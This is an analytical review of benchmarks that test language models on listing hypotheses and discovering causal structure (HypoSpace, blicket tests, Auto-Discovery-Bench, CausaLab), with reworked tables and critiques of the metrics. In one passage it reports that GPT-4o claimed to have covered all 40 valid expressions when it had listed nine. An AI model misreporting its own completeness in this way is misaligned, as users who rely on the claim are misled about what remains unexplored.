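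Chen and colleagues call this pattern mode collapse. The term comes from research on image generators and describes a system that keeps producing the same few outputs when many are possible. On the six-variable graphs, for example, 72.8% of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, but it recovered only 6.7% of the graphs.

It doesn't fit the best-known result, the low scores on hard Boolean problems. There, every try is either a new correct expression, a repeat of a correct one, or invalid, and the published averages are enough to calculate the shares:

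| Model | New and correct | Correct but repeated | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 17.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.4% | 4.8% | 47.8% |
| Grok-4 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.8% | 13.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 54.0% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.0% | 55.6% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama kept repeating earlier proposals. The reasoning models wasted most of their tries on invalid proposals, and Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek rarely repeated a correct one.

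On the medium Boolean problems, Gemini's Validity, Uniqueness and Recovery were all 72.3%. If its failures had been ordinary wrong expressions, each would have counted as new the first time it appeared, and Uniqueness would have been higher than Validity. So the grading program seems to have rejected these proposals before comparing them with earlier ones, perhaps because they were unreadable or broke the limits on operators and nesting. When Chen and colleagues inspected the stronger models' failures on the hard problems, they found rule violations, along with invalid hypotheses and disguised duplicates. These models may have run out of short expressions and, in trying to avoid repeats, written ones that the rules didn't allow, which would be close to the opposite of mode collapse.

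### How much a random sampler would find

Chen and colleagues explain low Recovery with a calculation about random sampling. Suppose each try is an independent draw, and the model produces hypothesis h with probability p(h). One draw misses h with probability 1 − p(h), so N draws all miss it with probability (1 − p(h))^N. Adding up the chances of finding each of the M hypotheses, and dividing by M, gives the expected Recovery:

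$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Recovery}] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\left(1-(1-p(h))^{N}\right).$$

If the probabilities are very uneven, this number is small. Suppose K of the hypotheses have a total probability of α. Then N draws will find, on average, at most K + N(1 − α) different hypotheses. For example, if ten of 160 hypotheses have 95% of the probability, 160 draws will find at most 18 on average, or 11%, even if every draw is valid. More draws help only slowly, because a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million takes about a million draws to appear.

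The mathematics is correct, and Chen and colleagues are careful to say that it applies to any generator with uneven probabilities rather than to language models as such. But the same formula also shows how little a perfectly even generator would find. If every hypothesis has probability 1/M and the number of draws is also M, the expected Recovery is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{M} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

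This generator is equally likely to produce each hypothesis, yet it misses more than a third of them by chance. On the 160 graphs, GPT-5 and Gemini did better than the generator and Grok-4 did slightly worse. On the 125 block arrangements, all three did better. If the models' answers are treated as independent draws, these scores are almost no evidence of mode collapse.

However, the draws weren't independent. The paper calls them "independent samples" in one section, but in its description of each task, the model is given its earlier proposals. Independent draws also couldn't plausibly have produced the scores. A model that picked uniformly at random, with no memory of earlier picks, would find all 27 block arrangements in 27 tries about once in 40 billion attempts. Grok-4 averaged 99.8%, so it must have done this on nearly every problem.

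Because the models have access to their earlier answers, they should be compared with a solver that never repeats one, which would score 100%. By that standard, GPT-5 made a mistake in about 46 of its 160 tries on the large causal problems, and Grok-4 in about 68. The score doesn't show whether the models overlooked a graph in a long list of similar ones or failed to think of any graph that wasn't on it. To help separate these explanations, the program could easily be changed to reject each repeat immediately and ask again. If the model then soon produced a new graph, its difficulty would be with keeping track of the list, much like the difficulty models have with long deductions in Corr2Cause.

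### Randomness and extra tries

Chen and colleagues found no clear trend when they made the models' output more random, which might have helped if the models had a few strong favourites. They tested this on the hard Boolean problems by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks words other than the most likely one. At temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, Gemini recovered 46.0%, 49.9% and 50.3% of the expressions, Claude Opus 4 recovered 23.0%, 17.1% and 24.9%, and GPT-4o recovered 8.6%, 14.0% and 10.5%. Changing top-p, which cuts off the least likely words, made no consistent difference either.

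HypoSpace also tested the models with three times as many tries. With that many, a generator that picked hypotheses uniformly at random, without tracking its earlier picks, would find about 95% of them. GPT-4o's score fell by 1.4 points, Claude's rose by 1.8, and Gemini's fell by 9.9, to 37.3%.

The drop in the last result must come from a difference between the runs, such as other problems, a prompt that mentioned the new total, or chance. Extra tries can't lower Recovery within a run, because whatever a model finds in its first M tries still counts after 3M. Claude's scores suggest chance or the choice of problems, since it recovered 23.8% in the main test and 17.1% in the temperature test, at what appear to be the same settings. Differences of ten points or less in these experiments are probably best ignored. Even so, tripling the number of tries brought none of the three models near full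 coverage.

### The preference for simple hypotheses

Most of the hypotheses that models missed were complicated. On the six-variable graphs, 93% of GPT-4o's valid proposals had three arrows or fewer. Judging by Grok-4, which found almost all the correct graphs, only about 47% of them are that simple. Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the simple graphs and 36% of the others, while GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered both kinds at almost the same rate. On the hard Boolean problems, no model recovered any expression with four or five operators.

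Chen and colleagues also examined how three models explained their choices on one Boolean problem, with one observation and 40 correct expressions. GPT-4o listed nine and indicated that its list was complete. Grok-4 found 22 and Gemini 23, and both explained stopping by describing the list as sufficient or endless. A search for words such as "simple" and "straightforward" in the models' reasoning showed that all three favoured short expressions. This is weak evidence about why the models chose their answers, since a keyword count can't show whether a stated reason influenced them.

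Stopping early may have been reasonable on this problem. A single observation leaves at most eight truth tables, so many of the 40 expressions are equivalent. With AND, OR and NOT, two operators are enough for 14 of the 16 possible truth tables, and the other two (x and y differ, x and y agree) need four. Nearly every longer expression is therefore equivalent to a shorter one. Most scientists would prefer the shorter of two equivalent formulas and would not think they had missed an explanation. The bias is more worrying in the causal problems, where a graph with more arrows can make different predictions and be the true one.

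As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose stratified decoding. The program asks the model for hypotheses with exactly zero operators, then exactly one, then two, and so on, and each time reminds it not to repeat itself. (For graphs it would count arrows, and for blocks the number of blocks.) They report results for the Boolean problems. All the percentages are whole numbers of expressions out of 78, of which 49 have up to three operators and 29 have more, so the counts are easy to reconstruct:

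| Model | Found by the ordinary method | Found by stratified decoding | Of those, with more than 3 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 26 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Four models gained and three lost. The weak models, which had been repeating themselves, gained the most in relative terms. Chen and colleagues single out Grok-4's rise from 0% to 17.2% on complex expressions, which amounts to five expressions out of 29. Given how much scores vary between runs, net changes of three out of 78 could easily be chance.

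The method also relies on information that a solver wouldn't have. Chen and colleagues divide the tries among the levels in proportion to the number of correct answers at each, which they know only because a program has already listed them all. In a real investigation, nobody would know in advance that 29 of 78 explanations have more than three parts. A fair version would split the tries evenly, or move to the next level once the model stops finding anything new. GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek did worse even with this extra information, which suggests that asking for an exact level of complexity creates its own difficulties.

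### Training models to cover more answers

Chen and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, and the published results from 2026 come from small open models that researchers trained on HypoSpace problems. Two groups, Sinha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, each share an author with the HypoSpace paper. They draw many answers from a trained model without showing it the earlier ones, so the calculation about independent draws does apply here, as does the term mode collapse.

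Sinha and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning causes it. In this kind of training, a model tries a problem many times and becomes more likely to give the answers that earned a high reward. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer i, and $a_i$ its reward minus the average reward. In their simplified model of training, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j .$$

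If both answers are correct, they earn the same reward and $a_i = a_j$. This shared value is positive as long as the model still makes some mistakes, so the ratio of the more common answer to the less common one grows. As mistakes become rare, the average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer, $a_i$ shrinks towards zero, and the ratio grows more and more slowly. If every answer were correct, the ratio wouldn't change. Sinha and colleagues' equation therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that collapse onto a few answers is inevitable and exponentially fast.

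To fix this, they divide each reward by the share of tries that gave the same answer. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and proposes graph X twelve times and graph Y four times, and both are correct. Each X earns 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 and each Y earns 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The average is 2, so training makes Y more likely and X less likely until the two are equally common.

They trained Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, with and without this correction. On unseen problems, Recovery rose from 16.0% to 43.9% for graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for blocks and from 9.5% to 60.7% for Boolean expressions. These scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, because the problems are smaller and the sampling is different. But they do show that a model this small can learn to spread its answers much more widely.

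That training needs a program to check which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues study a method that instead treats the model's most frequent answer to each problem as correct and rewards only that answer. The result is the clearest case of mode collapse in this literature. After such training, 99.9% of the block arrangements that Qwen3-1.7B proposed were correct, but its average Recovery was 9.1%, and it found only 5.3% of all the correct arrangements in the test. The last two figures match those of a model that gives one correct arrangement for each of the 29 test problems and repeats it in all 27 tries. Choosing uniformly at random among the correct arrangements on each try, regardless of earlier choices, would give an average Recovery of about 78% on the same problems.

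In MS-TTRL, Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the model checks its own answers by working backwards from each distinct one eight times to see whether it fits the observations. Answers that pass at least seven of the eight checks count as correct, and the rarer ones among them get a larger reward. This raised Recovery on the block problems to 28.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and 57.1% for Qwen3-8B, about as high as training with the true labels did. Even small models seem to check answers easily on these problems, but they have to be trained to produce varied ones. On graphs, Qwen3-8B reached 61.7%, compared with 36.9% when the most frequent answer was rewarded.

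### What a short program would score

A program of a few dozen lines would get 100% on every measure. For the causal problems, it would generate each possible graph, follow the arrows from each disturbed variable, and keep the graphs that match the data. Six variables allow only about 3.8 million graphs, which a laptop can easily check. For the block problems, it would need three nested loops. Chen and colleagues use such programs to produce the answer key.

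HypoSpace therefore measures how well a model can list possibilities in text, one try at a time. A current model with a code interpreter would probably write a program that finds every explanation, but the 2025 scores don't measure that. The low scores on large problems are still relevant to a researcher who asks a chatbot for more explanations and concludes that none are left when it stops or repeats itself. In one small example, GPT-4o falsely claimed to have covered all 40 expressions.

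It is less clear that the benchmark measures creativity, as the title of its first version suggested. Exact grading requires a program to list every possible hypothesis, so a model has nothing new to invent. By contrast, someone who proposes a new mechanism for a disease has to think of variables that nobody had included. Chen and colleagues say they do not claim to evaluate real scientific discovery.

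The HypoSpace test closest to real science uses yeast data from a 2016 study of gene interactions. The data cover six genes involved in transport within the cell, and show whether the yeast survived without each gene and without both genes in seven of the possible pairs. The hypotheses are Boolean rules that say which deletions kill the cell. Adding the results for pairs reduced the number of rules that fit the data, and one pair reduced it more than any other. Yeast survives the loss of either gene in that pair but dies without both, which geneticists call synthetic lethality.

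The study is a very small test of language models. The models seem to have faced a problem with seven correct answers, because all the scores are multiples of one seventh and GPT-5 and Grok-4 have a Recovery of 100%. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini found six of the seven and repeated themselves once. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama each proposed between four and six different rules, none of which fit the data. Chen and colleagues, however, write in their introduction that more than 100 hypotheses remain consistent with the data and that models show the same collapse as on the artificial problems.

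## Blicket tests: comparing models with children and adults

HypoSpace gives a model fixed observations, and Chen and colleagues tested only models on it. The blicket test, an older puzzle from developmental psychology, lets the learner experiment, and researchers have given it to children, adults and language models. The learner puts objects on a machine, which lights up when the right ones are on it. Psychologists call the right objects blickets, a made-up word, and they look no different from the rest. The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and what rule determines when they turn the machine on.

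Most studies use two rules for what turns the machine on. Under the "any" (disjunctive) rule, a single blicket is enough, while under the "all" (conjunctive) rule, the machine needs every blicket at once. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday examples: either an intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm, while a heart attack might require both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility. Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine, but they differ in the equation that determines whether the machine turns on.

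### Three tests and 32 hypotheses

A hypothesis is a set of blickets and a rule. N objects have 2^N possible sets, so two rules give 2^(N+1) hypotheses. That is 32 for four objects and 512 for eight, though a few are counted twice because the rules agree when there is only one blicket. Suppose there are four objects, A to D, and the learner tries A alone, B alone, and then both together.

| Test | Machine | "Any" hypotheses left | "All" hypotheses left |
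|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 16 | 16 |
| A alone | off | 8 | 14 |
| B alone | off | 4 | 13 |
| A and B together | on | 0 | 1 |

If any one blicket were enough, A and B could light the machine together only if one of them could do it alone. Neither did, so the three results exclude the "any" rule. Under the "all" rule, the blickets must be among A and B, since nothing else was on the machine. Because neither is enough alone, both must be blickets, however many other objects there were.

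Researchers measure the value of a test by its information gain, the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses before the test divided by the number after it. The two failures yield 0.5 and 0.4 bits, and the success yields 4.1. A learner with no reason to favor any hypothesis would do best to start by testing two objects at once, because the machine would light up under half of the 32 hypotheses.

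### Four-year-olds and adults

*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how readily children and adults accept the "all" rule. Participants first watched demonstrations of how the machine worked, then saw new objects tested on it. Object A failed alone, object B failed alone, and A and C together succeeded. Nobody tried C alone, so either C is enough or the machine needs both A and C.

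After demonstrations of the "all" rule, four-year-olds tended to infer that A was a blicket too, and adults mostly didn't. According to the review *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, both groups initially thought combinations were the less likely explanation, but the children were much better at changing their minds. The same pattern appeared in a later study of low-income children and adults in Peru.

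### The text version

Early language models could hardly do the task. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Google's LaMDA scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on four versions of it, compared with 3.42 on an easy question about gears. The researchers suggested that such learning might require real-world exploration and not be possible from language alone.

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model moves one object on or off the machine per step, for up to 32 steps, and can stop early. It then gets its full record back and must say whether each object is a blicket. A trial counts as correct only if every answer is right. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and two sizes of Gemma 3, with at least 16 trials for each combination of model and prompt.

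All of them did worse with eight objects than with four, and they generally did worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. To find out why, GX-Chen and colleagues scored exploration separately, by the share of hypotheses that a model's tests had eliminated. With eight objects, their averages convert to these numbers of hypotheses left at the end, out of 512:

| Explorer | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
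|---|---|---|
| Program that maximises expected information | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |

Results varied widely between trials, and a few trials in which a model stopped almost immediately can raise its average a lot. The random explorer also used all 32 steps, while GPT-4o typically stopped after 18 or 19. But the program needed only about 13 steps under the "all" rule and 15 under the "any" rule, so the models had plenty of steps.

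To score inference separately, they gave every model the same records of exploration. Under the "all" rule, all the models did better with the program's record than with GPT-4o's, which shows that poor exploration had caused some of their wrong answers. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score with the program's record, even though that record rules out all but one hypothesis. GPT-4o still did worse under the "all" rule.

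As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose having the model write down between 16 and 96 hypotheses as short Python functions. A program runs each function on the results so far and discards any that gets a result wrong. The model then picks an action meant to refute the remaining hypotheses, or writes more if none remain. These eliminations use new evidence from the machine, unlike the questions in Roy and Parbhoo's loop for Corr2Cause. Scores rose with the number of hypotheses, and the gap between the two rules closed.

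However, the prompt for this method also included a sentence instructing the model to consider only rules that need one blicket or all of them. In the ordinary prompts, blickets switch the machine on by "some hidden rule", so the model had to think of the "all" rule itself. Part of the improvement may come from the added sentence, and including it in the ordinary prompts would have been an easy control.

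### Adults who run their own tests

GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated, in text, the experiment with ambiguous evidence. Most models answered like the adults and tended not to count A as a blicket, even after demonstrations of the "all" rule. In a separate comparison of exploration, the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the "any" rule than under the "all" rule. Children explored about equally under both rules in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), averaging 12.39 actions under the "any" rule and 12.45 under the "all" rule.

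But the adults in the older studies only watched, while the models in the main game chose their own tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 study, let 102 adults and six models explore four objects freely. The table shows how many got both the rule and the exact set of blickets right.

| | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
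|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Every row, including the one for adults, shows the gap. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and its successful trials under the "all" rule took an average of 10.4 tests, against 11.2 for adults. Samiei and colleagues chose their "top human" participants for having answered perfectly, so no model could have beaten them, although the researchers emphasise that even strong models remain below this group. The model scores are less certain than 24 trials would suggest, because the trials were six arrangements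 of blickets run four times each, with the randomness setting at zero.

Another 102 adults each watched a replay of one explorer's tests. Under the "all" rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the explorers, although both groups had seen the same evidence. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and 12% succeeded. Adults' performance therefore depends heavily on the procedure, so a model may resemble adults who watched without resembling those who experimented.

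### A rule that changes halfway

In all these experiments, the machine follows one of two standard rules. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested what happens when neither kind of rule fits all the evidence. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had five objects and up to 75 steps. It made no mistakes on the two standard rules, so they added a version in which the rule changes without notice. At first the machine needs objects A and B to light up. After it has lit up three times, it needs C, D and E instead.

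They added two components to the agent. The first is a four-stage plan that the prompt repeats at every step: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify. The second is a set of four monitors, for which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the recent steps and gives scores from 0 to 10. One monitor, for example, checks whether a rule that used to work has stopped working. If its score is 6 or more, the program sends the agent a message that the rule seems to have changed and adds a stage to the plan for investigating the change.

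| Agent (50 trials each) | Correct overall | Stopped right after the third activation | Correct after seeing the machine light up under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 35 (70%) | 7 (14%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| with the plan | 34 (68%) | 14 (28%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| with the plan and monitors | 45 (90%) | 3 (6%) | 41 of 43 (95%) |

The middle column reflects a flaw in the test. An agent that stops right after the third activation has seen no evidence against the answer "A and B", but the grading program marks it wrong because the rule has just changed. The plan made such stops more common because it led the agent to the third activation more often, while the monitors made them less common.

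In the last column, the plan accounts for nearly all of the gain. The difference from the plain agent is moderate (Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages, is 0.59) and barely statistically significant (p = 0.038). The monitors' effect on early stopping is about as large (h = 0.62) and has stronger statistical support (p = 0.003). Alderete and colleagues defined the measure in the last column after seeing the results of an earlier run. Each agent's behaviour also determines which of its trials count, so the measure compares different sets of trials.

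The researchers interpret the results as evidence that agents need extra components to enlarge their set of hypotheses. But the plain agent did this without them in 22 of 30 cases with the harder rule, and in 79 of 81 when the new rule needed only one object. In its eight failures on the harder rule, it named all five objects as blickets. It had evidently noticed the change but not worked out which objects were blickets, which it could have done by starting with all five on the machine and removing them one at a time. The monitors didn't invent any hypotheses. The researchers wrote all four in advance to suit the benchmark's conditions, and they acknowledge that the agent only selects from them.

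The components made no reliable difference in two other versions. When A and B together worked only 70% of the time, the three agents scored between 73% and 77%. When the order of placement mattered, the plain agent scored 20% and the full one 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. These low scores may show a real limit, but in both versions the agents were told that the machine follows either the "any" rule or the "all" rule, so to succeed they had to conclude that their instructions were wrong.

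### Where the preference for "any" comes from

Much of the gap seems to come from poor exploration. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the "all" rule isn't inherently harder, because their program, which explores perfectly, solves both kinds of problem in about the same number of steps. But random moves left about twice as many hypotheses open under the "all" rule, because the machine rarely lights up when both blickets have to be on it. A model that explores with little planning would face the same difficulty even if it had no preference between the rules.

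A sensible prior may explain some of the rest. In one trial, according to its own summary, DeepSeek-R1 added objects until all eight were on the machine and the machine lit up, then took the last one off and put it back. It concluded that this last object was the only blicket. That record fit 128 hypotheses, and the model chose the only one with a single blicket, much as models in HypoSpace favoured simple hypotheses. There were actually two blickets. The guess was reasonable, but the model should have kept testing. People also prefer simple hypotheses, and Lucas and colleagues found the behaviour of both children and adults consistent with a Bayesian model, in which learners weigh prior beliefs about kinds of rules against the evidence.

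But no prior can justify a wrong answer when only one hypothesis is left. In another trial, GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that one of the two blickets had lit the machine by itself, and concluded from this that the other was not a blicket.

GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models picked up the preference from text written by adults, but the only evidence so far is that the models resemble adults. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (2015) suggests that adults are less open to unusual rules because they know more and because their minds are less flexible and exploratory. Training text could plausibly pass on the effects of knowledge, but it is harder to see how it would pass on a less flexible mind. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on a different causal task, and most models did not show the typical human errors. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built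 on DeepSeek-V3, also handled the program's records almost perfectly, while V3 did not. So even if the preference comes from the text, later training can largely remove it from inference.

GPT-5's and Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that the gap was mostly a weakness of models from 2024 and early 2025. Sonnet's perfect scores are weaker evidence than GPT-5's because its prompt named both rules, and nobody has tested it with the vaguer prompts from 2025.

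The comparison with children is the least closely matched. The four-year-olds handled real objects, only three at a time, and had to remember what had happened, while the models read a complete written record. In the ambiguous test, "only C" fits the evidence even after demonstrations of the "all" rule, if a machine that needs "all" its blickets can have just one. The count of 512 hypotheses includes such machines. A model that answers "only C" may be applying the rule literally, whereas a child who has just watched two objects work together has good reason to expect another pair.

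## Auto-Discovery-Bench and CausaLab: recovering a hidden graph by experiment

In the blicket test, every arrow points from an object to the machine, so the learner only has to find out which objects have an arrow. In Auto-Discovery-Bench and CausaLab, the hidden graphs have arrows among all the variables, and the model has to work out the whole graph by experiment.

*Auto-Bench* (Chen, Anumasa and colleagues, 2025) tested five models. Its 2026 revision renamed the benchmark Auto-Discovery-Bench and added two 2025 reasoning models, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the variables are coloured objects. When the model intervenes on an object, every object downstream of it changes colour, but the object itself does not. The feedback has no noise. In each round, the model proposes a graph and picks its next intervention. The game ends when the graph is right or after 2N rounds, where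 N is the number of objects.

As in HypoSpace's causal problems, these interventions can't distinguish the chain A→B→C from the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C. The grading program therefore checks only which objects can reach which others along the arrows. It stores a graph as a table K, in which $K_{ij}$ is 1 if an arrow runs from i to j and 0 otherwise. The entries of the matrix power $K^n$ count the routes that consist of exactly n arrows, so the program computes

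$$R_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} (K^n)_{ij} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and accepts any graph with the same R as the true one.

This makes the best strategy simple. Each intervention reveals one row of R, so a model can find the answer in N interventions, without designing clever experiments, if it tries every object once and keeps a complete and accurate record of what changed.

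On graphs of ten objects, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 20 trials. They averaged about 11 rounds, the number needed to try each object once (one round before the first result and ten after it). GPT-4o succeeded in three of 20 trials. In the 2025 version, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o solved every three-object graph, but Qwen, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B never solved a ten-object graph.

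The stopping rule also makes the task easier. The game ends as soon as the model's answer is right, so the model never has to judge whether it has enough evidence, and it can tell from each further round that its last answer was wrong.

### Reading changes from a table

Chen and colleagues suspected that the older models were losing track of the data, so they designed a separate test in which the model runs no experiments. It gets a finished table of colours, with one row per observation, and has to mark which objects changed from each row to the next. A few lines of code could do this perfectly. Each model saw 100 tables of each length, with and without an instruction to explain its answer. The scores below are the percentages of tables in which every mark was right.

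| Rows | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with reasons | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B, with reasons | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 99 | 6 | 30 | 69 | 52 |
| 5 | 13 | 100 | 1 | 31 | 26 | 29 |
| 10 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Giving reasons helped GPT-4o greatly, but only on the shorter tables. Its accuracy fell from 91% at ten rows to 28% at fifteen. With a constant error rate per row, it would have fallen only to about 86%, so longer tables also made GPT-4o less accurate on each row. Within 20-row tables, accuracy was lower for the later rows.

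The test involves no causal question, so it shows that these models could fail at ten objects without any weakness in causal reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also distinguishes planning steps from carrying them out, and argues that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for limits on reasoning.

It is harder to say how much of GPT-4o's 15% this explains. By the end of a ten-object game, the record has about eleven rows. At that length, GPT-4o was usually right if it gave reasons and never right if it didn't. The game's answer format puts the table of changes before the reasons, which is probably closer to the condition without reasons. Asking for the reasons first would have been an easy way to test this. Chen and colleagues say that planning, the format and the wording of the prompt may also have contributed.

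The 2025 paper described the results as a sign of an important gap between machine and human intelligence. The perfect scores in the revision suggest that the gap was limited to one generation of models. A model with a true success rate of about 86% could still succeed in all 20 trials, but the graph task has little room left to measure improvement. The revision also has a somewhat harder task, in which models recover a formula. With five variables and two irrelevant ones, Grok-4 solved 90% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60%.

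### Crystals on Planet X

Yang and colleagues released CausaLab in May 2026. It has numbers instead of colours, leaves the decision to stop to the model, and grades a prediction as well as a graph. The model plays a video game set in a laboratory on "Planet X", where crystals have properties such as temperature, radiation and pH, and a resonance frequency that depends on some of them. One hidden SCM governs all the crystals. In the standard version every relationship is linear:

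$$X = b + \sum_{p} w_p\, p,$$

where the sum runs over the parents of X, and b is a starting value. The starting values of the properties differ from crystal to crystal, while that of the frequency is always the same. There is no measurement noise.

The agent starts with two records of earlier crystals. It can experiment on a third crystal by shifting the starting value of one property at a time and observing how the other properties and the frequency respond. With k variables, including frequency, it has 4(k − 1) interventions, which is 12 for four variables and 24 for seven. Finally, it goes to a "reactor" that holds another crystal, reads that crystal's properties and enters its frequency. Opening the reactor locks the experimental equipment, so the agent cannot collect more data.

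At every step the agent also fills in a form with its notes, its reasoning, all the data so far, its current hypothesis and its next experiment. If the form breaks the rules, the agent gets up to two chances to correct it. A program parses the hypothesis (the arrows and the equation for the frequency), so Yang and colleagues can follow how it develops and compare the final version with the hidden SCM. Task accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent enters the right frequency for the reactor crystal.

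### A correct prediction from half a graph

Suppose radiation (R) affects temperature (T), and temperature affects frequency (F):

$$T = b_T + 2R, \qquad F = 50 + 3T.$$

The agent has three records of earlier crystals:

| Crystal | Radiation | Temperature | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 170 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 185 |
| 3 | 5 | 60 | 230 |

The frequency is always 50 plus three times the temperature. No equation with radiation alone fits, and if the agent includes both properties in the equation, the coefficient of radiation is zero. But the link between radiation and temperature is hard to see, because $b_T$ was 20 for the first crystal, 5 for the second and 50 for the third.

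The reactor crystal has a radiation of 30 and a temperature of 70. The agent correctly answers 260, but its hypothesis contains only T→F, one of the true graph's two arrows. Precision is therefore 1, recall 1/2 and edge F1 0.67. The missing arrow does not affect the prediction because the agent can read the reactor crystal's temperature directly.

Two experiments would complete the graph. Raising radiation by 10 raises temperature by 20 and frequency by 60. Raising temperature by 10 raises frequency by 30 and does not change radiation. So radiation affects temperature, and not the reverse. There is also no direct arrow from radiation to frequency, because the 20-point rise in temperature accounts for the whole 60-point rise in frequency. An agent in Auto-Discovery-Bench could not make this last inference, because it sees only that a variable changed, not by how much.

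### Records, interventions and both together

Yang and colleagues varied the evidence they gave GPT-5.2-high (GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting). Each row covers one run on each of 50 hidden graphs.

| Variables | Evidence | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 records | 90% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 records, up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
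| 6 | up to 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 12 records | 100% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 3 records, up to 12 interventions | 96% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | up to 3 interventions | 100% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The study's best-known result is the contrast between the first and third rows. With records alone, the model predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its edge F1 was only 0.47. With interventions, accuracy fell to 80% and F1 rose to 0.80. The fall in accuracy, from 46 correct runs to 40, could be chance. The rise in F1 is far too large to be chance, and it also appears with four variables.

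The project page, *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, summarises the first row as "The right number, the wrong graph." This is misleading, because the model's graph from 20 records was incomplete, but the precision column shows that every arrow in it was correct. A separate score for arrows into the frequency was also perfect, so the model had found all the direct causes of the frequency and listed nothing else, exactly like the agent in the crystal example.

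Leaving the other arrows out was also reasonable. The frequency has the same starting value in every crystal, so its equation fits the records exactly, and enough records determine it. The other properties' starting values vary and are hidden from the agent, so their equations never fit exactly, and 20 records are often too few to determine an arrow's direction. The prompt includes an instruction to be explicit about anything that remains ambiguous, but the list of arrows has no way to express "linked, direction unknown". Guessing would probably have raised the model's F1.

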